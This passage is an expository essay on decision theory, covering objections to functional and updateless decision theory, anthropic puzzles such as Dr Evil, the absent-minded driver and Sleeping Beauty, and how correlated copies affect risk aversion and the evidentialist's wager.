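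Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent case with no supernatural predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents.

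Alice is holding a low card and will play only once. If she hides it, she gives up 25 cents to follow a policy that would help her only if she had a high card, and she knows she doesn't. People who keep secrets do something similar when they decline to answer even harmless questions, so that declining reveals nothing when the answer matters.

### Choosing what one knows to be worse

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent knows which state the world is in and what each option will yield, it should choose the option that yields the most. Functional decision theory (FDT) violates this principle whenever it recommends giving up something for a benefit that has already arrived or never will.

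His example is meant to make the violation hard to accept. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take the left one. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anyone else. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb.

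Demski accepts this result. He thinks the description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge policies by the chances of each outcome before agents face the boxes. People who would take the left box even with a bomb in it pay nothing and burn once in a trillion trillion cases. People who would take the right box almost always pay $100. By this standard, the left-box policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill would answer that you make your choice when you are already in front of the bomb and know it.

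A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the case doesn't specify whether the predictor's simulation of you sees a bomb. If the simulation sees an empty left box, it will take that box, as anyone would, so a real bomb means that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. In that case UDT recommends the right box, as common sense does. The two conflict only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

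The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, since the person is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

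Another of Schwarz's examples is close to the open gift game. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz compares the options of a man who already exists, and concludes that he would have a much better life if he followed CDT. A supporter of FDT could compare policies instead, and reply that, by the man's own values, a family that follows FDT's recommendation does better than one that ends with his father.

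Schwarz argues that whether followers of FDT do better depends on the comparison. An agent that follows CDT does better than one that follows FDT when both face the same blackmailer, but FDT may do better if we count how often each kind of agent meets a blackmailer. MacAskill suggests keeping both comparisons, using CDT to judge both acts and what kind of agent to be. It can then be best to be a cooperative agent even though each act of cooperation is a mistake, much as some causal theorists already say about taking one box.

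Schwarz also proposes changing agents' goals rather than their decision theory. If a prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent can reduce their combined sentence and never increases it, so CDT no longer recommends confessing. In the gift game, an agent that follows CDT gives if it wants units on all days, and it doesn't need to imagine its procedure producing a different output. Changing goals in this way wouldn't make anyone pay Omega, but Schwarz thinks problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours.

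### If the procedure gave a different answer

To follow FDT, an agent has to work out what would happen if its procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. For a fixed procedure and a fixed input, this is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement like this. If FDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem, then assuming that it recommends two implies both that the second box is empty and that it is full.

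Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call it perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In their defence, mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of its choice would change. Schwarz wonders why they need the impossible supposition, since an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, which is possible.

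Demski and Garrabrant show how a program that reasons about its own choice can go wrong. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. One statement it could try to prove is "If I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing." If the program proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can therefore prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the statement then does have a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

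We can easily compare policies in the gift game because we are outside it and can imagine different agents in the same place. Demski and Garrabrant note that this already separates the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the game has to make that separation itself.

The agent also has to decide which other agents' choices its procedure's output determines. MacAskill observes that a predictor might rely on something much simpler than the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she could do fairly well by asking where people come from. FDT would presumably treat the link between nationality and choice as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

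MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign on every answer that would be positive on ours, and no sign on every answer that would be negative. It might be computing the negative of each sum, or its makers might use the minus sign to mean "positive". This problem is more serious for agents with different designs than for two runs of one program with the same input, where any reasonable interpretation of one run also fits the other. Demski thinks that other theories face related problems, and that FDT is an attempt to deal with them directly.

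### Where to judge the policy from

UDT tells the agent to choose the policy that looked best from a particular earlier point of view. Demski and Garrabrant say that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. But a real agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

Prior probabilities can also reverse the advice. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose that, before meeting either, you expect to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The usual reply is that the problem concerns Omega and nobody has a reason to expect No-mega. But that is a claim about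 the right prior probabilities, which UDT does not supply.

Some agents never had the earlier point of view. If someone builds a program after Omega's coin has landed, and the program's initial beliefs already include the result, paying never looked good to it. The agents in the gift game start afresh each day, so they never agreed on a policy with each other. Their designer may have compared the policies, but the agents may not share the designer's goal.

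An episode-bound goal makes this harder because it refers to "my present episode", which doesn't pick out a day from the standpoint of an agent that doesn't yet know which day it is. In the discussion below MacAskill's post, one commenter argues that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness. UDT uses a utility function over whole histories of the world, with no pointer to which person in them is "me", so it in effect forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. On this view, an updateless agent in the gift game gives partly because its goal is no longer episode-bound.

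Another commenter suggests that a selfish agent could become updateless from now on, and count only the copies that have already made the same observations. In front of the bomb, such an agent takes the right box. In the gift game, an agent that did this after learning the date would take, as Dai's agent does when it stops caring about the other days.

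## Allow for not knowing which episode one is in

Suppose an agent in the gift game wakes up, looks at the wall and reads "day 12". It already knew that there were thirty days and thirty copies, so it learns only which copy it is. Until it looked, it had self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which copy one is or which episode one is in, even when one knows everything else about the world. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, similarly separates hypotheses about what the world is like from hypotheses about who one is in that world and what time it is.

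In the sealed gift game, a CDT agent with an episode-bound goal is no more generous when it doesn't know the date, because taking is better on every day. But in some cases, an act's effect on the agent depends on which copy the agent is. An agent that cares only about itself may then act as if it cared about a copy, because it might be that copy.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will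 torture him.

Before the message arrived, Dr Evil might have decided to ignore any such threat, since he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. After reading it, he knows that two people are in exactly the state he is in, and that one of them faces torture. Let d be the probability he gives to being Dup, T the harm that surrendering would spare him if he is Dup, and L what he would lose by surrendering if he is Dr Evil. Surrendering is better when

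d × T > (1 − d) × L

This needs no concern for anyone else, and no correlation between the two men's choices. CDT and EDT agree about it.

Elga argues that d should be one half. He proposes that if two predicaments belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike, you should think them equally likely. Without the restriction to one world, you would have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat with your present experiences, which Elga calls absurd.

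In his argument, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while a man called Al sleeps. However it lands, they duplicate him, and both men wake up in the same state. According to Elga, Al's probability for heads should be 10% when he wakes, and it should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al. More controversially, it should be 10% if he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together these claims imply that he should give a 5% probability to being Al with heads, 5% to being the duplicate with heads, and 45% to each of the same two possibilities with tails. He should therefore think he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al.

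To support the controversial claim, Elga changes the story so that only one man wakes up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has gained no evidence about the coin, so his confidence in heads should stay at 10%. Elga thinks he shouldn't become confident of heads just because he remembers being Al, since he knows the duplicate would have the same memories.

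Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's reasoning repeats a familiar mistake from the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which many people wrongly see no advantage in switching doors. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects to the principle itself. He thinks such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, treating someone who has no idea how likely something is as if he knew the odds were even. But Dr Evil may not need an exact figure for d. If torture is ten times as bad for him as giving up his plans, he should surrender as long as d is above 1/11.

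### The absent-minded driver

Dr Evil's choice doesn't affect how likely he is to be Dup. In other cases, an agent's policy also affects how often it will be in each position. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

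Each junction is like an episode, since the same procedure runs at both and the second run has no memory of the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that in 1957 the mathematician John Isbell interpreted such problems as describing an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times.

The driver can't get home by always exiting, which yields 0, or by always driving on, which yields 1. He does better if he tosses a coin at each junction, for an average of 1.25. If p is the probability that he drives on at a junction, he gets home with probability p × (1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

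V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the maximum by setting the derivative, 4 − 6p, equal to zero. The best plan is to drive on with probability p = 2/3, for an average payoff of 4/3.

The trouble starts when the driver reaches a junction. Under this plan, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three fifths of his arrivals at a junction are at the first, so he gives that a probability of 0.6. If he now reconsiders p for the rest of the trip, its value appears to be

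W(p) = 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

Keeping p = 2/3 is worth 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8. He seems to have good reason to make exiting much more likely, although his goal is the same and he always knew he would reach a junction.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox and think it is clearest when the driver can't randomise. He leaves the bar planning to drive on. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. But if this reasoning leads him to exit here, it would also have led him to exit at any earlier junction. He must therefore be at the first junction, where exiting is worth 0, so he should drive on.

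A driver avoids wanting to revise his plan in this way only if he plans to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, less than he would get by following the best plan he could make at the bar.

### What the driver controls at a junction

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider at a junction than in the bar, but deny that there is a paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein quote them in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they hold that at one junction he can determine his action only there, not at the other junction, "where he isn't". He also knows that he will reason the same way at both. On their account, the calculation of W(p) is wrong because it changes his behaviour at both junctions at once.

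To apply their reply, keep the probability of driving on at the other junction at 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 4 if this is the second junction and 0 if it is the first:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If he drives on, he gets 1 if this is the second junction. If it is the first, he goes on to exit with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, for an average of 2:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

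The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The plan is ratifiable, meaning that if he follows it, every act it might lead to is still best. No other value of p is ratifiable here. His reason to drive on exactly two times in three comes from the comparison of plans in the bar, since the tie doesn't favor that probability over any other.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this a plausible way to understand the problem but see no compelling reason to treat it as the only one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind at one junction shouldn't take this as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This disagreement is close to the dispute between CDT and EDT. Aumann and his co-authors hold the choice at the other junction fixed, as a follower of CDT would.

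Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a driver who can control both junctions. At each junction, a program computes a rational p, and he is then offered a replacement program that uses some other probability for the rest of the trip. If the first program gives 2/3 and he believes he has refused any earlier offer, he should accept a replacement that gives 1/3, because W(p) then applies. But a driver who always accepted would do so at the first junction and average only 1. He would never receive the offer at the second junction, so he would be wrong to assign a probability of 0.4 to being there when he receives it.

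Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that these agents, unlike the driver, can adopt different strategies. If one always exits and the other always drives on, their average payoff is 2, because they get home whenever the one who drives on acts first. Two runs of one procedure can't adopt different strategies like this unless something distinguishes them.

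Even if the driver keeps to his plan, he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at a junction. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that at a junction he would refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip, although he considered it a fair price in the bar. The values differ because trips that end at home or at the motel reach both junctions, so they count twice among his arrivals. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) makes the general point that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

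### Halfers and thirders

The driver's 0.6 depends on counting arrivals at junctions rather than trips. Philosophers dispute this way of counting in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

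Halfers give heads a probability of 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. They consider the two awakenings equally likely if the coin landed tails, so they give Monday a probability of 3/4. Thirders consider all three possible awakenings equally likely, so they give heads a probability of 1/3 and Monday a probability of 2/3. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls the halfers' rule the self-sampling assumption and the thirders' rule the self-indication assumption. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, the coin would have landed heads in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings.

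These probabilities don't determine what Beauty should do until one adds a decision theory. In Armstrong's example, each time she wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Let its price be x, and assume for now that she wants the largest total profit over all her awakenings. On Sunday, she would work out that a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

because she will buy two coupons if the coin lands tails. She should therefore plan to pay up to 2/3.

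After she wakes, a follower of CDT considers only the coupon in front of her. She pays up to 2/3 if she is a thirder and up to 1/2 if she is a halfer. A follower of EDT reasons that if she buys now, she also buys at any other awakening, so tails is worth 2(1 − x) to her. If she is a halfer, she does the same calculation as on Sunday and pays up to 2/3. If she is a thirder, she pays up to 4/5, because she counts the second coupon twice, in the probability of tails and in the profit.

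The driver can also count by trips instead of arrivals, as a halfer does. With p = 2/3, one trip in three ends at the first exit, so a halfer gives such a trip a probability of 1/3. He divides the remaining 2/3 equally between the two junctions, so his total probability of being at the first junction is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The next table gives the results for both problems. The CDT rows show the value of p at which exiting and driving on are equally good. The EDT rows show the value of p with the highest expected payoff, given that the driver uses it at both junctions.

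| | Highest price for the coupon | Probability of driving on | Average payoff of that driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, thirder | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT, halfer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, halfer | 1/2 | About 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT, thirder | 4/5 | About 0.53 | 1.28 |

Armstrong also notes that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows CDT. So nobody can infer Beauty's probabilities from her choices without knowing her decision theory, or vice versa. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies general versions of the two successful pairings as alternatives to the best plan made in advance. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a later paper by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, studies such problems in games with several players.

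The other two pairings can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with the same structure as Beauty's. At each awakening, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT values the bet at 5 cents, so she accepts it. But she accepts it twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake. If the coupon costs 75 pence, she buys it and loses an average of 12.5 pence per experiment.

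*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) argues that thirders who follow CDT always maximise their expected total payout in additive problems, which include ordinary bets like these, while halfers who follow CDT sometimes don't. This favours thirders only if CDT is right. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) argues against evidential decision theory using a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose overall. But in 2013 James Shaw designed a more complicated game for Beauty in which, he argued, thirders choose wrongly and halfers choose rightly under both decision theories.

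Even a thirder who follows CDT may not choose the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan is always ratifiable on the thirders' way of counting, but other plans may be ratifiable too. In the case of the thousand copies, for example, if each copy expects the others to keep their units, keeping its own is best under CDT, even if it knows that it might be any of the thousand.

### How far CDT can follow a plan made in advance

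For the driver and Beauty, the other parties are exact copies of themselves at other junctions and awakenings, while in Newcomb's problem the other party is a predictor. Scott Aaronson and others have suggested that a follower of CDT should wonder whether she is the real agent or a simulation the predictor is running to find out what the real agent will do.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out the consequences in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, taking one box is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, so she can follow CDT and still take one box.

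If the predictor is less reliable, it matters how the agent assigns the probabilities. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and after tails, she simulates the agent and predicts what the simulation does, so she is right 75% of the time. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one run of the agent after heads and two after tails. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the agent should assign a probability of 1/4 to being in a simulation if the agent is a halfer, and 1/3 if the agent is a thirder.

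A thirder and a halfer who follow CDT will then both take one box when the prize is $1 million, but not when it is much smaller. With a prize of M dollars, the plan made in advance is to take one box whenever 0.5M > 1,000, or M is above $2,000. The thirder takes one box when M/3 > (2/3) × 1,000, which is the same condition. The halfer takes one box only when M/4 > (3/4) × 1,000, or M is above $3,000, so she departs from the plan when the prize is between $2,000 and $3,000.

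A predictor might not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction, because something that always acts as she does deserves the same treatment as a copy. This resembles the idea of a shared rule, but they point out that in functional decision theory, the agent's choice determines both the prediction and what she then does. In the simulation approach, she influences only one of these, depending on who she is, and doesn't know which.

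This reasoning also requires the simulated agent to care about how much money the real agent receives. If each wanted money only for itself, the simulation would gain nothing by getting the box filled. The same condition applies to the gift game. Suppose an agent wants day 12 to go well and knows it is equally likely to be day 11's agent or day 12's. Giving adds 10 units to day 12 if it is day 11's agent and subtracts 1 if it is day 12's. The average gain to day 12 is 4.5 units, so even a CDT agent gives. But if the agent's goal is indexical, covering only the day it is in, it still takes.

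Sometimes the other agent is neither a copy nor a predictor that runs one. Cooper and colleagues imagine Dorothea and her twin Theodora in a prisoner's dilemma, with a complication. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming new memories, faces the choice on two separate awakenings, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that her own probability of cooperating, p, is evidence about Theodora's probability at each awakening, F(p). In one version, the relation is

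F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

If Dorothea always defects, Theodora still cooperates one time in six, and if Dorothea always cooperates, Theodora does so five times in six. Cooper and colleagues find a way for Dorothea to be "inside" the formula that gives these odds. It is the formula one would get if, each time Theodora woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora wakes twice, so she would run six simulations. Counting as a thirder would, Dorothea should think she has a 1/7 chance of being herself and a 6/7 chance of being one of the simulations. With these beliefs, CDT allows the plan that would have been best in advance.

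Only relations that can be written as certain polynomials have an exact model of this kind. For other continuous relations, Cooper and colleagues use a series of models that come closer and closer to the real problem. They also give a more direct rule for dividing probability between oneself and the agents that depend on one's policy, without imagining simulations. The rule works whenever the relation is differentiable (has a definite slope at every point). They prove that CDT then always allows the best plans made in advance.

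Cooper and colleagues also prove that the method has a limit. In some problems, a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes another agent's behaviour, as it would if Theodora cooperated only with someone who was certain to cooperate. For some of these problems, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs will always reconcile CDT with the best plan.

A critic might also object that Dorothea has no evidence that Theodora is running six simulations of her. She gets 6/7 by working out what she would have to believe for the plan to be the right choice under CDT, whereas people normally decide what to believe before they decide what to do. A follower of EDT can cooperate without these beliefs.

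### When values do the work of probabilities

Armstrong avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders by not asking Beauty for a probability of heads after she wakes. He uses only the coin's chance of heads before the experiment, the fact that the copies make the same decision, and what the copies value. His first principle is that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they share its preferences and remember the commitment. The price then follows from the Sunday calculation, and is 2/3 if the copies care about their total profit.

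If the copies care about their average profit instead, tails is no longer worth twice as much. Each coupon gains 1 − x after tails and loses x after heads, so the policy is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and they should pay only up to 1/2. The same copies, with the same coin and the same coupon, now behave as a halfer who follows CDT would. They have changed what they value, not how likely they think tails is.

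In a variant, nobody exists on Sunday, and the coin decides whether a machine creates one agent or two. Under Armstrong's second principle, agents should decide as they would if an earlier Beauty had existed, since the options and results are the same. So the prices for total and average profit don't change.

Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because an earlier agent can't commit successors who want different things. Armstrong calls the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and assumes that after heads the machine is equally likely to create either one. Beauty might count only what happens to her own body. She might instead count whoever exists after heads, since that agent would be psychologically just like her, but only herself after tails. These are the values of the possible outcomes to her:

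| What Beauty counts | Heads, only Beauty exists (chance 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (chance 1/4) | Tails, both exist (chance 1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average profit | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Whoever is psychologically her | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

To get the prices in the last two rows, Armstrong adds a third principle, that two groups of agents facing the same possible joint choices and the same payoffs should decide alike. He acknowledges that a follower of CDT could object, because the principle assumes that each copy may treat the others' choices as tied to its own. He replies that even such an agent would want other agents, including its own future copies, to follow the principle.

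On the average view, if Beauty averages over everybody she cares about and not only her copies, the price depends on people who have nothing to do with the experiment. It rises from 1/2 with no outsiders to 4/7 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows. Armstrong compares this to a standard problem for halfers, who have to decide which observers to include when they calculate how likely they are to be any one of them.

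Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* extends the approach to agents that aren't identical. It lets two agents assume a link between their choices if the assumption would make itself true. For example, if both assume that they will choose alike, they reason in the same way and do choose alike. They can't assume that they will choose differently, because they would still reason in the same way and choose alike. An agent accepts any such self-confirming link with another agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the original chances. Armstrong describes this as the version of updateless decision theory for self-locating problems. The theory isn't yet complete, because agents that differ may have to negotiate over who gets more of the gains.

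Carlsmith would keep the probabilities. He treats the choice between the thirders' rule and the halfers' as a question about what to believe, and argues that the thirders' is better. Armstrong's results don't rule out an answer to that question, but they do show that paying a price of 2/3 is poor evidence that Beauty is a thirder. A halfer who follows EDT would pay the same price, and so would an agent that had no opinion about the coin but wanted the largest total.

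Dr Evil's values can also settle what he should do. If he wants only the plans of the man on the moon to succeed, he should hold out even if he is 99% sure that he is Dup, because nothing that happens to Dup affects that goal. If he cares equally about both men and knows that they will choose alike, he should surrender when T is greater than L, whichever man he is. He needs a value for d only if he cares about himself alone, whichever man he is. In that case, if he accepts Elga's figure of one half, he should again surrender when T is greater than L.

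## Allow for very many copies and for doubt about the right theory

A program can run a million times in sealed rooms, with no run able to observe or affect another. Even if the agent's goal covers every room, having so many copies often doesn't change what the agent should do.

### A million rooms and the same choice

Suppose that each copy chooses from the same options, and that option A produces u(A) units in the room where a copy chooses it. The goal counts the total over all N rooms. If the copies are sure to choose alike, the value of A under EDT is

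V(A) = N × u(A)

Under CDT, a copy affects only its own room, so option A is worth u(A) plus whatever the other rooms produce, which is the same for every option. If each of a million copies chooses between 3 units and 2 for its own room, an EDT agent compares 3 million with 2 million, and a CDT agent compares 3 with 2. Both choose the 3 units, as does an agent with an episode-bound goal, which ignores the other rooms.

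The copies needn't be perfectly correlated. Suppose there are M others, and each goes through the same reasoning as this copy with probability c and otherwise chooses independently of it. Under EDT, A is then better than B by

(1 + cM) × (u(A) − u(B))

Adding copies or strengthening the correlation makes this difference larger but can't change its sign. The ranking could reverse only if enough copies tended to choose B when this copy chooses A.

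Copies mattered in earlier examples because their results didn't add up room by room. In the gift game, an act in one episode produces units in another. In the case of the thousand copies, a unit achieves nothing unless about 900 copies spend theirs. Even when the results do add up, copies can change the choice if the agent dislikes risk, is unsure which decision theory is right, or is correlated with agents that have different goals.

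### Why a crowd can afford to gamble

An agent is risk-averse if it sometimes prefers a sure thing to a gamble with a higher average result. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that followers of EDT can't be risk-averse in practice when they make moral decisions.

Suppose an agent can either produce 1 unit for certain or take an even chance of producing 3 units or none. It values an outcome at the square root of the total number of units. If it is alone, the certain unit is worth √1 = 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, so it chooses the certain unit.

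Suppose there are 100 perfectly correlated agents, and each would toss its own coin. If they all take the sure thing, the total is 100, which is worth its square root, 10. If they all gamble, the total averages 150 and has less than 1 chance in 2,000 of falling below 100. Its square root averages about 12.23, so under EDT each agent should gamble. The same is true with only two agents, since the gamble is then worth about 1.48 and the sure thing 1.41.

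The agents' choices have to be correlated and the outcomes of their gambles independent. If a single coin decided all 100 gambles, the total would be 300 or nothing. The expected utility would then be 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66, so the agents should take the sure thing.

A follower of CDT would also gamble in this example if it believed that the other 99 agents were each producing 1 unit. It would compare √100, which is 10, with the average of √99 and √102, which is about 10.02. The gamble has the higher value because the agent's square-root function is nearly straight over such a small part of a large total.

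Lara Buchak's theory of risk makes the contribution of EDT clearer. It values an option by starting from the worst result and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the gamble is worth 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to a single agent, so the agent takes the sure thing, which is worth 1. A follower of CDT who knows what the others are producing also takes the sure thing, because their output adds the same amount to both options. For 100 agents who follow EDT, gambling is worth about 141.5 and the sure thing 100, so they gamble.

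The number of agents needed can be much larger. In Wilkinson's example, one can either save one person from drowning for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. A thousand repetitions are enough to favour the gamble under the square-root function. Wilkinson says that they are also enough under Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, but this seems to be a mistake, since more than 16,000 are needed. For any finite number of repetitions, some agents will be too risk-averse to gamble. Under some utility functions, such as 1 − 2⁻ᵛ for a total value of v, no number of repetitions is enough to favour the gamble.

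Wilkinson therefore relies on an infinite number of agents. Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many agents almost identical to any one of us. The total value is then infinite whatever they choose, so ordinary addition can't rank the options. Wilkinson instead uses a principle called Expansionism. To compare two outcomes, one picks a point in space and time, adds up the differences in value within a certain distance of it, and keeps increasing that distance. An outcome is better if the sum eventually stays in its favor, whatever the starting point.

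By the strong law of large numbers, the average of infinitely many independent gambles is practically certain to equal the expected value. In the first example, the gamble therefore averages 1.5 units per agent and the sure thing 1, so Expansionism ranks the gamble higher. Even a very risk-averse agent should prefer the gamble, because its overall outcome is practically certain to be better. If the two options have the same expected value, which one has the higher total can keep changing as the region grows, and Expansionism usually gives no ranking.

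An agent might doubt that the universe is infinite. Wilkinson thinks a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 is enough, because an infinite gain at those odds outweighs any finite loss. A risk-averse agent can reject this if its utility has an upper limit or if it ignores small probabilities, but Wilkinson argues that these attitudes lead to bizarre choices in other cases.

He also considers whether distant agents' luck might be linked. For example, a rescue method that fails here may be bad everywhere. He answers that the law of large numbers still holds if this link fades towards zero with distance, as he expects. But the link wouldn't fade if the uncertainty were about something that is the same everywhere, such as a law of nature, and the gamble would then be like the case where one coin decides for everybody.

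All this assumes that the agent cares about results everywhere and adds them up. An agent with an episode-bound goal cares only about the result in its own episode, so the other copies' results don't reduce its risk. It can follow EDT and still choose the guaranteed option.

### The evidentialist's wager

Correlated copies multiply the stakes under EDT by 1 + cM but leave the stakes under CDT unchanged. This matters to someone who is unsure which theory to follow, though not to someone certain of EDT, for whom every option's value grows in proportion. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that, because of this difference in stakes, an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

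The main example is a Newcomb problem about medicine. A transparent box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. An opaque box contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by 1 life.

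Suppose the agent gives EDT a probability of e and CDT the rest, and weighs the lives at stake under each theory by its probability. With M other agents facing the same problem, she should take one box when

e × 8.8 × (1 + cM) > 1 − e

With no other agents, e must be above about 0.10. If e is only 0.01, the factor 1 + cM must be above 11.25, so eleven perfectly correlated agents are enough. If each is correlated at only 1%, she needs just over 1,025 of them. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers modest. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives, and some of those people will presumably reason as the agent does.

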